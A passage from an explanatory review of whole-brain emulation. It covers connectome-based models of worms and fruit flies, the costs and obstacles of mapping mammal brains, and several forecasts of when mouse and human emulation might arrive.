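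Feng and colleagues' run took about 48 minutes, but they do not say how much activity it simulated. Groups usually simulate seconds of activity at this scale, so the run was probably hundreds or thousands of times slower than real time.

Sandberg and Bostrom had expected even early emulations to run close to real time. Most simulations of their day ran a hundred to a thousand times slower than the brain, which they attributed largely to researchers choosing models that filled the available computer and waiting as long as they found acceptable. This fits C2, which became slower when the team filled Dawn's larger memory. It may also explain why faster machines have not closed the gap, since researchers have used much of the extra capacity for larger or more detailed networks.

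Detailed models are further behind the roadmap's dates. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a mouse has 0.1% of a human's synapses, which would allow emulation about 11 years earlier at any given level of detail. At the electrophysiology level, a computer able to run a mouse brain would therefore arrive in about 2022. The 2025 simulation of a mouse cortex on Fugaku had 9 million neurons with hundreds of compartments each, for a total of a few billion compartments. The roadmap's figures imply a trillion for a mouse, more than a hundred times as many. Even with the smaller model, Fugaku took up to 32 seconds to simulate each second of activity.

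## What does an emulation need that a neuron count does not measure?

Small animals are a good test of what emulation needs besides computing power, because computers have long been fast enough to simulate their nervous systems. Schons estimates in *Building Brains on a Computer* that a single chip from the 1980s could have run about 2,000 simple model neurons. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of its wiring since 1986, but nobody has emulated it yet.

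### The worm

The 1986 worm connectome took 15 years, much of it spent tracing neurons by hand with coloured pens on printed microscope images. It lists about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions (direct electrical connections between cells). The map combined parts of several worms, so it does not describe any individual. Zanichelli and colleagues report that as many as 40 to 50% of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex.

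Current models reproduce a few of the worm's movements, but not its sleep or its ability to learn which smells go with food. OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, can make a simulated body crawl, but its neurons send signals to the muscles and receive none from the senses. BAAIWorm, from 2024, includes sensory feedback, and its simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical much as a real one does. Its neurons have many compartments and 14 types of ion channel, but there are only 136 of them. The modellers checked five of these neurons against electrical recordings from real cells and based the rest on those five. They then adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from worms. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* describes BAAIWorm as a model of one kind of behaviour, not of a whole nervous system.

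The wiring alone is a poor guide to how signals travel through the worm. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used light to activate neurons one at a time in 113 worms and recorded which other neurons responded. They covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all pairs in the head, and compared the responses with those of a model based on the connectome. Responses did tend to be stronger in pairs where the model predicted a strong response, but across all pairs it explained none of the variation in response size. Agreement was still poor after the researchers adjusted the strength and sign of every connection to fit their measurements.

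Part of the explanation is that neurons also communicate outside synapses. They release neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that drift through the tissue and can affect cells not directly connected to the neuron that released them. In mutant worms that lack much of this signalling, the connectome predicted the responses somewhat better. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation that accounts for them.

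### How far wiring alone goes in the fruit fly

Wiring has been a much better guide in the fruit fly, whose brain has nearly 140,000 neurons. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) models the fly's connectome as a network of identical leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. The strength of each connection is its number of synapses multiplied by a constant, the model's only free parameter. Each neuron excites or inhibits others depending on its transmitter, which software had predicted from the microscope images.

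When the researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. This happened in every simulation with the real connection strengths but in only one of 100 with the strengths shuffled.

The group tested 164 of the model's predictions, and 91% agreed with experiments. Many came from a screen of 106 types of neuron, in which the researchers activated each type in living flies to see whether the proboscis extended. The model predicted that 11 types would cause extension. It was right about 10 of them and missed four others, so its accuracy on the screen was about 95%. But only 14 of the 106 types had any effect, so always predicting "no effect" would have been right 87% of the time. Excluding the screen, the model's accuracy was 84%.

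That is still impressive for a model with one adjustable number, and some of the predictions were new. For example, the model predicted that a class of taste neuron researchers had thought attracted flies to food would suppress feeding, and experiments confirmed this. But most of the predictions concern which neurons respond or matter, and Shiu and colleagues do not expect the firing rates to be accurate. The model's neurons are also silent until stimulated, so inhibitory neurons have nothing to inhibit when the researchers activate them alone.

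In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is head of engineering, connected this brain model to a simulated body. In the company's announcement, *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) credited the fly with "91% behavior accuracy". The figure almost certainly comes from the 164 predictions. Those predictions tested a brain model without a body, so they do not measure how closely the virtual fly behaves like a real one.

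Eon Systems' later technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more cautious. In the video, the fly walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. A few of the brain's output neurons set its speed and direction, while separate controllers trained to imitate real flies move the legs. The team chose by hand how strongly each output neuron affects the body. Simulated vision has little influence on what the fly does, and learning, hunger and hormones are largely missing. The company warns against treating the fly as proof that structure alone can produce a fly's full range of behaviour.

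Trained controllers make such demonstrations hard to interpret. Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington connected a worm's connectome to a simulated fly's body, trained an artificial network to translate between them, and got the fly to walk. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga says that any random network connected to the body in Eon's way might also produce walking, and that Eon has not published enough detail to show that its model does better. Shiu agreed that the result was "not a full blown copy of a fly". The same problem affects *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which used reinforcement learning to train a controller laid out like the fly's connectome. The controller moves a simulated fly stably, but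 much of that stability may come from the training.

Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues published a stricter test in October 2026, *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*. They simulated 172,433 neurons from the brain and nerve cord of one fly, used the same parameters as Shiu's group, and did not train the network. Their virtual fly reached 95% of the 32 odour sources in nine walled arenas. After they rewired the network at random, preserving each neuron's sign and number of connections, the fly reached 18%.

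The network supplies only a single number for how attractive the smell is. A rule written by the researchers computes each turn from the difference in smell between the fly's left and right sides. Removing the mushroom body, the insect's centre for learning about smells, stopped the fly from finding any source in an arena with three. When the researchers replaced the network's number with a constant, the same damaged fly found all three. The experiment is good evidence that the attraction depends on the real wiring, but not that the wiring computes the turns.

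Minnick and colleagues also tested 15 pathways with known functions, and seven passed. Some failures point to specific gaps in the map. The neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump could not activate the motor neuron for the jump, because the real connection is partly a gap junction and the connectome includes only chemical synapses. Adding the missing connection by hand fixed the problem. Steering neurons turned the virtual fly the wrong way when the rest of the network was silent, because in a real fly they work by reducing existing activity. With some background activity, one type of steering neuron turned it the right way.

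### Adding learning

A connectome records the synapses at the moment the animal died, so an emulation also needs rules for how synapses change. Minnick and colleagues added such a rule to one class of synapse in the mushroom body of their virtual flies. After they exposed the flies to an odour together with a punishment signal, none of the 20 went to the odour's source.

With the connectome exactly as mapped, the simulated flies avoided the source of an odour after a punishment signal, but they also avoided it when the signal came without any odour, so they had not learned about the odour itself. About two-thirds of the cells that should represent smells were active all the time, whereas in a real fly only 5 to 10% respond to a given odour. The simulated flies learned the association only after the researchers reduced one class of synapse to 15% of its original strength. They chose that value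 to match recordings from real flies, so even this simple kind of learning needed information that the connectome did not contain.

### Mapping a mammal's brain

The table shows how much of each nervous system scientists have mapped and recorded, mostly using figures from Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Animal | Neurons | Largest map of individual synapses | Most neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
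| Worm | 302 | Whole nervous system | About half |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain, proofreading unfinished | About 80% of the brain |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Whole brain and nerve cord | Tens of thousands |
| Mouse | 71 million | 1 cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | About 1 million |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 cubic millimetre, under a millionth of the brain | Small samples in patients |

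To map a brain, researchers preserve it, cut it into very thin slices and photograph them with electron microscopes. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people proofread the result to correct its mistakes. Much of the proofreading remains unfinished even for the two small mammalian samples. In the human sample, people have fully proofread only 104 of about 16,000 neurons.

The cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from around $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. At $100 per neuron, reconstructing a mouse brain would cost about $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. A 2023 report from the Wellcome Trust, a British research foundation, estimated that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and proofreading it another $7–21 billion. Twenty microscopes would need about five years to collect the images, and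 the whole project could take 17 years.

Schons now thinks a mouse connectome is possible in about five years for $100 million, or $1.40 per neuron. The estimate relies on three recent advances. Researchers can swell brain tissue to 20 times its normal size, so that faster light microscopes can make out the connections. They can also label neurons with combinations of proteins that give each cell a distinctive colour, which makes it easier to trace. And Google's PATHFINDER software has greatly reduced the work of proofreading.

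These advances have not yet produced a whole mouse connectome, and the estimate looks optimistic. PATHFINDER allows proofreading of about 67,200 cubic micrometres per hour. A mouse's brain is roughly 330 to 500 cubic millimetres, so proofreading all of it would take 5 to 7 million hours. If those are hours of human work, $100 million would cover only $13 to $20 an hour, with nothing left for imaging. The coloured labels or better software would have to eliminate most of the remaining proofreading.

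Storage is another obstacle. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, images of a mouse brain would take up about an exabyte (a million terabytes), and images of a human brain 2,000 to 2,800 exabytes. The best compression methods shrink image data up to 128-fold, which would still leave at least 16 exabytes for a human brain. The finished list of connections would take up far less space than the images.

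A finished map can also be inaccurate. In the connectome that Minnick and colleagues used, the neurons that represent smells average 37 outgoing connections, compared with about 200 in an earlier map of another fly. Most of that gap is probably due to synapses the software missed.

### Synapses and cells

Electron microscope images show where synapses are but little about the molecules that determine their effects. Even whether a synapse excites or inhibits can be uncertain. In the fly connectome, for instance, software predicted that a large neuron called APL excites the cells it contacts, but experiments have shown that it inhibits them. Swelling the tissue for light microscopy preserves many of its molecules, so researchers can label particular proteins and may be able to estimate each synapse's strength and type more accurately. They would still have to establish how the labels relate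 to strength.

Neurons with the same connections can also behave differently, depending on their ion channels and how easily they fire. Schons estimates that even a simple model neuron has 100 to 10,000 parameters, which comes to 8.6 trillion to 860 trillion for a human brain. Modellers reduce the number they have to measure by assigning typical values to all cells of the same type, as the Allen Institute did in its mouse models. That may be good enough to study how a typical cortex works, but in an emulation of one person it could erase important differences between cells.

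### Recordings to test against

Modellers usually get the values that structural images cannot provide from recordings of living brains, and they need further recordings to test the result. Nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons individually and at the same time. The most comprehensive recordings use calcium imaging, in which engineered proteins glow when a neuron is active. This method usually captures only 1 to 30 images per second, too few to distinguish many individual spikes. Even the worm is difficult to record, because its head swings and bends as it crawls.

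In mice, researchers can image about a million neurons some 20 times per second, which gives 20 million measurements per second. Schons calculates that recording every neuron in a mouse brain 200 times per second would require 14 billion measurements per second, 700 times as many. A human brain would require 17.2 trillion. Better cameras or computers will not be enough, because light does not penetrate far into living tissue and electrodes damage it.

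Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect mapping to progress much further than recording, since preserved tissue can sit under a microscope for years. They recommend collecting both kinds of data from the same small animals, along with molecular data, and working out rules that predict a neuron's activity from its structure. Modellers could then apply those rules to a mammal whose brain they can map but not fully record. The plan is sensible, but the rules may not hold in mammals. Many of the worm's neurons do not fire spikes, for example, so a rule that works for them could fail in a mouse.

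### Can modellers copy a brain without understanding it?

Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap rests on the hypothesis that modellers can emulate a brain without a theory of how its parts together produce thought. They would need a complete inventory of those parts and the local rules by which each one changes. If the inventory and rules were accurate enough, running the program would produce the right behaviour. Shiu's fly model gives this idea some support, since its builders did not program in how the feeding circuit works.

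Modellers have to fit every value they cannot measure, usually by adjusting it until the model does what they expect. Very different settings can give equally good results. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (Liu, 2026) describes an earlier project that trained 50 models of the fly's visual system. In one group of models, a type of motion-detecting neuron preferred movement in one direction, while in another group it preferred the opposite direction. The two groups had almost identical errors on the training task, 5.297 and 5.316, so these errors alone could not show which group was right about the fly.

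Liu also found that the method of tuning a model can reverse a conclusion about the wiring. In a model of the mushroom body that learned 60 odours, the real output wiring was more accurate than a shuffled version by 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, even when Liu tuned each version separately. When Liu allowed only settings consistent with measurements from real flies, the real wiring was less accurate by 0.09. The result depended on the share of active cells that belonged to one subtype. At the share that imaging suggests, about 44%, the model with the real wiring could not learn at all. Real flies do learn, so Liu concludes that the model is inadequate. Other findings held up under every method of tuning, including that the fly's sense of direction depends on its real wiring.

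More recordings would rule out some of the wrong fits, but the number needed could be very large. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a project that trained artificial networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict the worms' neural activity for about 20 time steps, or 14 seconds. Extending this to 180 steps, about two minutes, would take recordings from an estimated 8,400 worms. Experiments that activate chosen neurons should be more informative than passive recordings, because they show what causes what.

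Fitting also makes it harder to find out which of the roadmap's levels of detail is sufficient. If modellers leave out something important, they may compensate by adjusting other values, and the model will then fail only in situations they did not test. Researchers can check for this in small animals by adding or removing one mechanism at a time and seeing which behaviours change. The fly results suggest that the level needed depends on the behaviour. Shiu's model could trace the feeding circuit without gap junctions, but the escape pathway in Minnick and colleagues' model needed one. An emulation of a person would have to get every behaviour right, including learning over years, so it would need at least as much detail as the most demanding behaviour requires.

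### The case for large simulations

Large simulations are still useful before these data exist. The Digital Brain, the 2024 simulation on graphics processors, showed that thousands of processors could exchange spikes well enough to keep its network running. It simulated about five minutes of activity at 1/120 of real time, which would have taken around ten hours. According to Schons, its builders extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one of the authors. Such a scan is far too coarse to show individual connections, so the simulation could not reveal how that person's neurons were connected.

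Large-scale simulation software takes years to develop, and its problems often appear only at full scale, as NEST's did on the K computer. Finding these problems early also helps engineers design the next machine. If engineers waited for a complete mammalian connectome before starting, neuroscientists might have to wait for the software.

Simulations can also test theories that don't depend on one individual's wiring, such as the theory of memory that the Stockholm group examined in 2006. As the 2018 overview *OpenWorm* points out, modellers control every detail of a simulation, so they can remove a component far more easily than in a living animal. A failed prediction can also help experimenters decide what to measure next. Liu's showed how much depends on which cells in the mushroom body are active.

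Adding neurons does not automatically increase these scientific benefits. When Minnick and colleagues' escape pathway failed, they could trace the problem to a missing gap junction because the rest of the circuit came from a real fly. In a human-scale network with random connections, almost any guess could have caused a wrong result. Such a network tests a theory well only if the theory predicts something that should hold for most networks of that type.

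Once a mouse connectome exists, the computing should be comparatively easy. Schons estimates that simulating a mouse brain with the simplest model neurons would take about 20 GPUs, compared with the 14,012 that ran the Digital Brain.

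## When do broader forecasts expect whole-brain emulation?

Forecasts that account for scanning and neuroscience as well as computing power mostly put human emulation between the late 2040s and about 2125, decades later than the 2019 date that IBM and the 2008 roadmap derived from supercomputer speeds. The forecasts differ partly because they are for different things. Some are for a copy of one particular brain, some for a generic human brain, and one for a simulation that need not be an emulation.

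### Sandberg's model: waiting for the last technology

Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the roadmap, later tried to combine the separate requirements into one date. His *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014) generated 100,000 possible futures by drawing each uncertain quantity at random, then counted how many had produced an emulation by each year.

For each future, the model first draws the level of detail that emulation turns out to need, usually within about one level of electrophysiology on the roadmap's scale. That level determines the computing power required. The model then draws a budget between $1 million and $1 billion, and a curve for the future price of computing. Sandberg got the curve by fitting an S-shaped line, which rises steeply and then levels off, to a random sample of historical data. The hardware is ready in the year when the budget can buy enough computing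 power to run one emulation in real time.

Sandberg had no comparable data for scanning and neuroscience, so he used his own guesses. In his model, research on scanning whole brains begins in a random year within the next 30 years and succeeds about 10 years later, give or take 10. The work of turning a scan into a running model begins in the same year, but its duration is much less certain, with a standard deviation of 30 years. Emulation arrives once hardware, scanning and neuroscience are all ready.

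The last of several uncertain dates tends to fall later than any of them would alone. Suppose that hardware, scanning and neuroscience are each equally likely to be ready in any year from 2030 to 2070, independently of one another:

- Chance that any one of them is ready by 2050: 1/2
- Chance that all three are ready by 2050: 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8
- Year by which all three have an even chance of being ready: 2030 + 0.794 × 40 ≈ 2062, because 0.794³ ≈ 0.5

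Each of the three technologies has a median date of 2050, but the median for emulation is 12 years later. The gap would be smaller if the three dates were positively correlated, as the scanning and neuroscience dates are in Sandberg's model because they share a starting year.

Among the futures in which emulation arrived, a quarter had it by 2053, half by 2064 and three-quarters by 2080. Only 2.4% had it before 2040. In 20% of all futures, computers never became good enough. If those are included, half of all futures have emulation by the early 2070s, although Sandberg warns against treating the 20% as a serious estimate.

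The results depend heavily on the curve for computing prices, as Sandberg found by trying two alternatives.

| Price data and curve | Median date, if emulation arrives | Middle half of dates | Hardware never sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main data, S-shaped | 2064 | 2053–2080 | 20% |
| Older data, S-shaped | 2059 | 2047–2074 | 51% |
| Exponential, no levelling off | 2115 | 2101–2129 | 0% |

In *Computing cost floor soon*, a blog post, the economist Robin Hanson objected to the S-shaped curve in an earlier version of the model, which used the older data and had the cost of computing approach a permanent floor by about 2040. Hanson found it "crazy implausible" that artificial computing would remain more expensive than brains forever, or that the money available for such a project would never grow. The objection is reasonable, but removing the floor by using an exponential curve moved the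 median date for emulation 51 years later, because that curve followed the slow long-term trend in prices instead of the faster improvement after 2000.

Prices since then fit the main version better than the exponential one. If performance per dollar keeps growing tenfold every 6.3 years, as it has for the leading supercomputers since 2008, a machine able to run an emulation at the roadmap's electrophysiology level would cost $1 billion in about 2046 and $1 million in about 2065.

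The guesses about scanning and neuroscience are harder to defend. Sandberg assumed that brain-scale scanning would begin between 2014 and 2044, with an average of 2029. Twelve years later, nobody has begun to scan a whole human brain at the resolution needed to see synapses. Ruling out the years that have passed moves the average start to 2035. Sandberg also saw no good way to estimate how long interpreting a scan would take, since researchers will not know what kind of problem it is until they have solved much of it. He described the whole model as largely a combination of "the author's own guesses".

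Hardware was the last technology to arrive in 56% of the successful futures, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. The order affects how much warning people would get. If hardware comes last, researchers will probably have emulated small animals years before computers can run a human brain. If neuroscience comes last, a breakthrough could follow decades of apparent failure, and by then computers might be cheap enough to run many copies of an emulation at once.

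### Igarashi's dates for three mammals

Jun Igarashi, a researcher at RIKEN in Japan who worked on the 2025 simulation of a mouse cortex, based his forecast on measured trends in supercomputing, cell-type classification, connectomics and large-scale recordings of neural activity. *Future projections for mammalian whole-brain simulations* (Igarashi, 2025) estimates that a whole mouse brain could be simulated at the cellular level around 2034 and a marmoset's around 2044. A human brain would probably come later.

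Igarashi gives no year for the human brain, but we can estimate one from his dates for the mouse and marmoset. A marmoset has about 630 million neurons, roughly nine times as many as a mouse, and he allows ten years for that step. A human has 136 times as many neurons as a marmoset, so at the same pace the human simulation would come in the mid-2060s. This is a rough extrapolation from only two points, and it assumes that difficulty grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of neurons.

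A cellular-level simulation represents each neuron separately, but it need not be an emulation, since modellers could give each neuron the typical properties and wiring of its cell type. If emulation takes longer than such a simulation, Igarashi's dates are the earliest that his trends allow for emulation.

His standard still requires much more than matching the human neuron count. He wrote that nobody had simulated a whole human brain as of 2024, and attributed this to a lack of both brain measurements and computing power. The Digital Brain reached the human neuron count in December 2024, but without a map of individual connections.

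Igarashi's group had earlier made a forecast about computing alone. *Large-Scale Simulation of a Layered Cortical Sheet of Spiking Network Model*, from 2019, describes a simulation on the K computer of a sheet with more than a third of the area of the human cortex. The group calculated that a full cortex and cerebellum together would need more than four times the resources, and expected the exascale machines of the 2020s to run realistic spiking simulations of the whole brain. CerebroSim came close to fulfilling that prediction in 2026, though its synapses are random and unchanging, so it is debatable whether the simulation is realistic. The gap between the 2020s and a date after 2044 suggests roughly how much longer it may take to obtain the data than to build the computer.

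### The view from emulation researchers

The 2025 *State of Brain Emulation Report* is the most detailed recent review of the field. Schons, who led the project, thinks researchers could create an accurate emulation of a fruit fly or a zebrafish larva between 2029 and 2034. If that succeeds, Schons expects the first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s, for about $1 billion, and the first human one by the late 2040s, for tens of billions.

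Schons calls these dates optimistic and gives margins of error of ten additional years for the mouse and 20 to 50 for the human, which could push the human date to between the late 2060s and the late 2090s. The estimates come from conversations with experts and informed guesses about trends, not from a formal model like Sandberg's.

Extrapolating from a mouse, Schons puts the cost of the first human connectome at about $100 billion, more than the budget suggested for the whole first emulation. The late 2040s are plausible only if mapping becomes several times cheaper or a sponsor pays much more. The field is also small. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on the goals of brain emulation.

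Schons also expects the first emulations to combine data from many individuals, so they would be generic brains without anyone's memories or personality. WBE in the strict sense, a model of one particular brain, would be a further step, and Schons gives no date for it.

In May 2026 the Allen Institute also wrote that human emulation was "likely a few decades away", and repeated the estimate of three to eight years for a fly or a zebrafish. This adds little independent support, because the institute was summarising the same report, which one of its own researchers, Anton Arkhipov, had helped to write.

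The report's summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), names "more and higher quality experimental data" as the main need, ahead of hardware and algorithms. In Sandberg's 2014 model, by contrast, hardware was the most common cause of delay. The difference may reflect how far computers have come since then, but hardware could again be the limit if emulation needs much more detail than simple model neurons provide.

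### A two-year plan for a mouse

Eon Systems, which connected a fly's connectome to a virtual body, has a much faster schedule. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported in March 2026 that the company planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years, and eventually a human one. TBPN Digest's *Dr. Alex Wissner-Gross on the first multi-behavior fruit fly brain upload* (2026) says Eon's co-founder predicted that people will be able to move their minds to the cloud in 5 to 10 years. It summarizes an interview and misspells the company's name, so the wording may not be exact.

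The mouse date is hard to reconcile with the data that will exist by then. According to Schons, a programme that the US National Institutes of Health launched in 2023 aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028, and to have the infrastructure for a complete wiring diagram by 2033. Eon would have to overtake that programme within two years, or build its mouse from an incomplete map and guess the rest. Eon described its fly as "still very much a work-in-progress". Philip Shiu, who leads the company's engineering, also co-wrote the 2025 report, so people who know the same evidence can differ greatly on dates, and a company that needs investors has an obvious reason to choose an early one.

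### What neuroscientists and forecasters expect

Neuroscientists in general are less optimistic than the people working on emulation. For *What are memories made of?* (2025), Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024. Some were experts on how the brain stores memories, and the rest had presented work at a computational neuroscience conference. The survey defined emulation much as the roadmap does and required behaviour indistinguishable from the original's.

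Participants gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that someone would have emulated at least one member of each species. The table shows the median answers.

| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The date for human emulation is less precise than it looks because participants had to choose from a list of years that jumped from 2095 to 2125 and then to 2150. Only 12.1% of the memory experts and 7.3% of the others responded, and about a quarter of those who started did not finish. The low response rate could have biased the results in either direction. People who know about memory or brain modelling are also not necessarily good at predicting when a technology will arrive.

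Most of these neuroscientists agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of connections and synaptic strengths, but they disagreed about which physical details a scan must capture. The median participant gave a 40% chance that a well-preserved brain, together with recordings from other members of the species, could in theory provide enough information for an emulation that reproduced its long-term memories. Adding recordings from the same animal before its death raised the figure to 62%. Their forecast date for human emulation therefore depends on more than engineering, because many participants doubted that a scan alone would ever be enough.

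The survey's forecasts and Schons's differ most usefully on small animals, because that disagreement should be settled within about eight years. The median neuroscientist gave only a 10% chance of an emulated worm, which has 302 neurons, by 2035, while Schons expects an emulated fly or fish by 2034 at the latest. Part of the gap may come from the choice of animal, since the worm is unusually hard to record, but the two forecasts can't both be close to right about how near the field is.

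On Metaculus, a website where volunteers make and update predictions, the forecast date for human brain emulation falls between these views. In 2025, the median answer from 173 people to the question *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) was November 2073, with a range from January 2042 to 2207. Sites like this can score short-term predictions and give more weight to people with good records, but forecasters won't get that feedback on a question about the 2070s in time to improve.

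### How AI could shorten the wait

AI already does much of the work of mapping brains, and further progress could bring all these dates forward. The clearest gain is in proofreading. Google trained its PATHFINDER software on thousands of human-checked reconstructions, so it can reject a join between two fragments when the resulting neuron would have an implausible shape. Schons says this reduces human proofreading by a factor of about 80.

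Even an 80-fold reduction in proofreading time is far too little for a human brain. A mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more to proofread by hand. If that fell to half an hour, 86 billion neurons would still occupy more than 20 million people for a year. AI therefore has to do almost all the remaining work as well, and many experts expect it to, according to Schons. *Connectomes*, a review from September 2026, also says that automated tracing and proofreading are beginning to make whole-brain maps feasible at scale, but finds significant difficulties in extending them to mammals.

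AI methods also help fit models to data. Newer simulators can calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect the model's error and adjust millions of parameters together, much as artificial neural networks are trained. Zanichelli and colleagues count this as a major advance since 2008. But when several sets of values fit the data equally well, faster fitting does not show which set matches the brain.

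Jain and Lichtman (2026) expect AI to drive much of the next progress in brain mapping, including predictive models of circuits. Such models could be very useful without being emulations. The digital twin planned at Stanford, which The Transmitter reported on, may be an example.

The largest gain might come from AI systems that plan experiments, write the software and direct laboratory robots. Schons doubts that this would speed up the whole process as much as it speeds up each part, because researchers must do dozens of steps in order and chemistry limits how fast many of them can go. A hypothetical project might need 12 years of analysis and programming and 8 years of preparing tissue, imaging it and testing the results. If AI did the analysis and programming a hundred times faster, the project would still take just over 8 years.

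Scanning alone would take a great deal of physical work. The Wellcome Trust's estimate for a mouse brain comes to 100 microscope-years. A human brain has at least 2,400 times the volume, so the same equipment would need about 240,000 microscope-years. AI could help engineers design faster instruments. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics*, a 2025 review, describes a mouse connectome as within reach but a human one as "a more distant goal", which may depend on new X-ray methods or running many microscopes at once.

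Learning how neurons change could be just as slow. A connectome shows each synapse at only one moment, so to study how synapses change over a week, researchers must compare many samples preserved at different times. Human neurons grown in a dish also need months to mature before they are useful for such experiments. If an emulation used the wrong rules for how neurons change, the mistake might not show for some time, because the emulation could answer questions sensibly for an hour and still form memories wrongly over a month.

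Once the first emulation existed, each new person would still need a new scan, but the rules by which neurons learn are probably similar enough in everyone that scientists could reuse most of them.

### Which comes first, emulation or advanced AI?

Some researchers became interested in emulation because they hoped it would make advanced AI safer. An AI system built like a human brain might share human values, which engineers find hard to specify. Schons started with this motive but is now less certain of it, given how fast AI is developing. To help, emulation would have to arrive early enough to affect how people build the most powerful AI.

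Metaculus forecasters think emulation is very unlikely to produce human-level digital intelligence before any other method does. In 2025, the 434 participants in *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016) put the probability at 1%. Under the question's rules, the emulated human would have to be "functioning, lasting, sane", and a competing system would have to equal people in most or all core cognitive abilities.

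The low probability is easy to justify. AI developers can change a program and test it the same day, and they use revenue from a working product to fund the next one. Emulation researchers have to wait for tissue and microscopes, have far less money, and have not yet finished emulating a worm.

If AI becomes able to do most neuroscience research, emulation could come well before the 2060s, but still only after the AI that made it possible. If AI progress stalls, emulation loses the best means of speeding it up. Emulation would have a realistic chance of coming first only if governments held back other AI for many years while brain research continued, or if sponsors funded emulation on a scale nobody has yet proposed.

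How soon emulation would follow is less clear. In 2025, forecasters answering a question that will_aldred (2024) posted on the same site gave a 1% chance that anyone would upload a human mind within five years of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work. That seems overconfident. Growing cells, scanning a brain and testing the result over long periods would probably take more than a year even with superhuman planning, but nobody knows how quickly such AI could build the necessary laboratories, or whether people would prioritize emulation.

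The table lists the forecasts by the year in which their makers produced or published them.

| Forecast | Year | What it predicts | Date | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg | 2014 | Human emulation, if it ever arrives | Median 2064 | Hardware in 56% of scenarios |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues | 2024 | Emulation of a worm, a mouse and a human | Medians 2045, 2065 and 2125 | Not stated |
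| Igarashi | 2025 | Cellular-level simulation of a mouse, a marmoset and a human | About 2034, about 2044, and later | Computing power and brain measurements |
| Metaculus | 2025 | Full emulation of a human brain | Median November 2073 | Not stated |
| Schons | 2026 | Generic emulation of a fly or fish, a mouse and a human | 2029–2034, 2030s and late 2040s | Experimental data |
| Eon Systems, in The Decoder | 2026 | Emulation of a mouse | By 2028 | Not stated |
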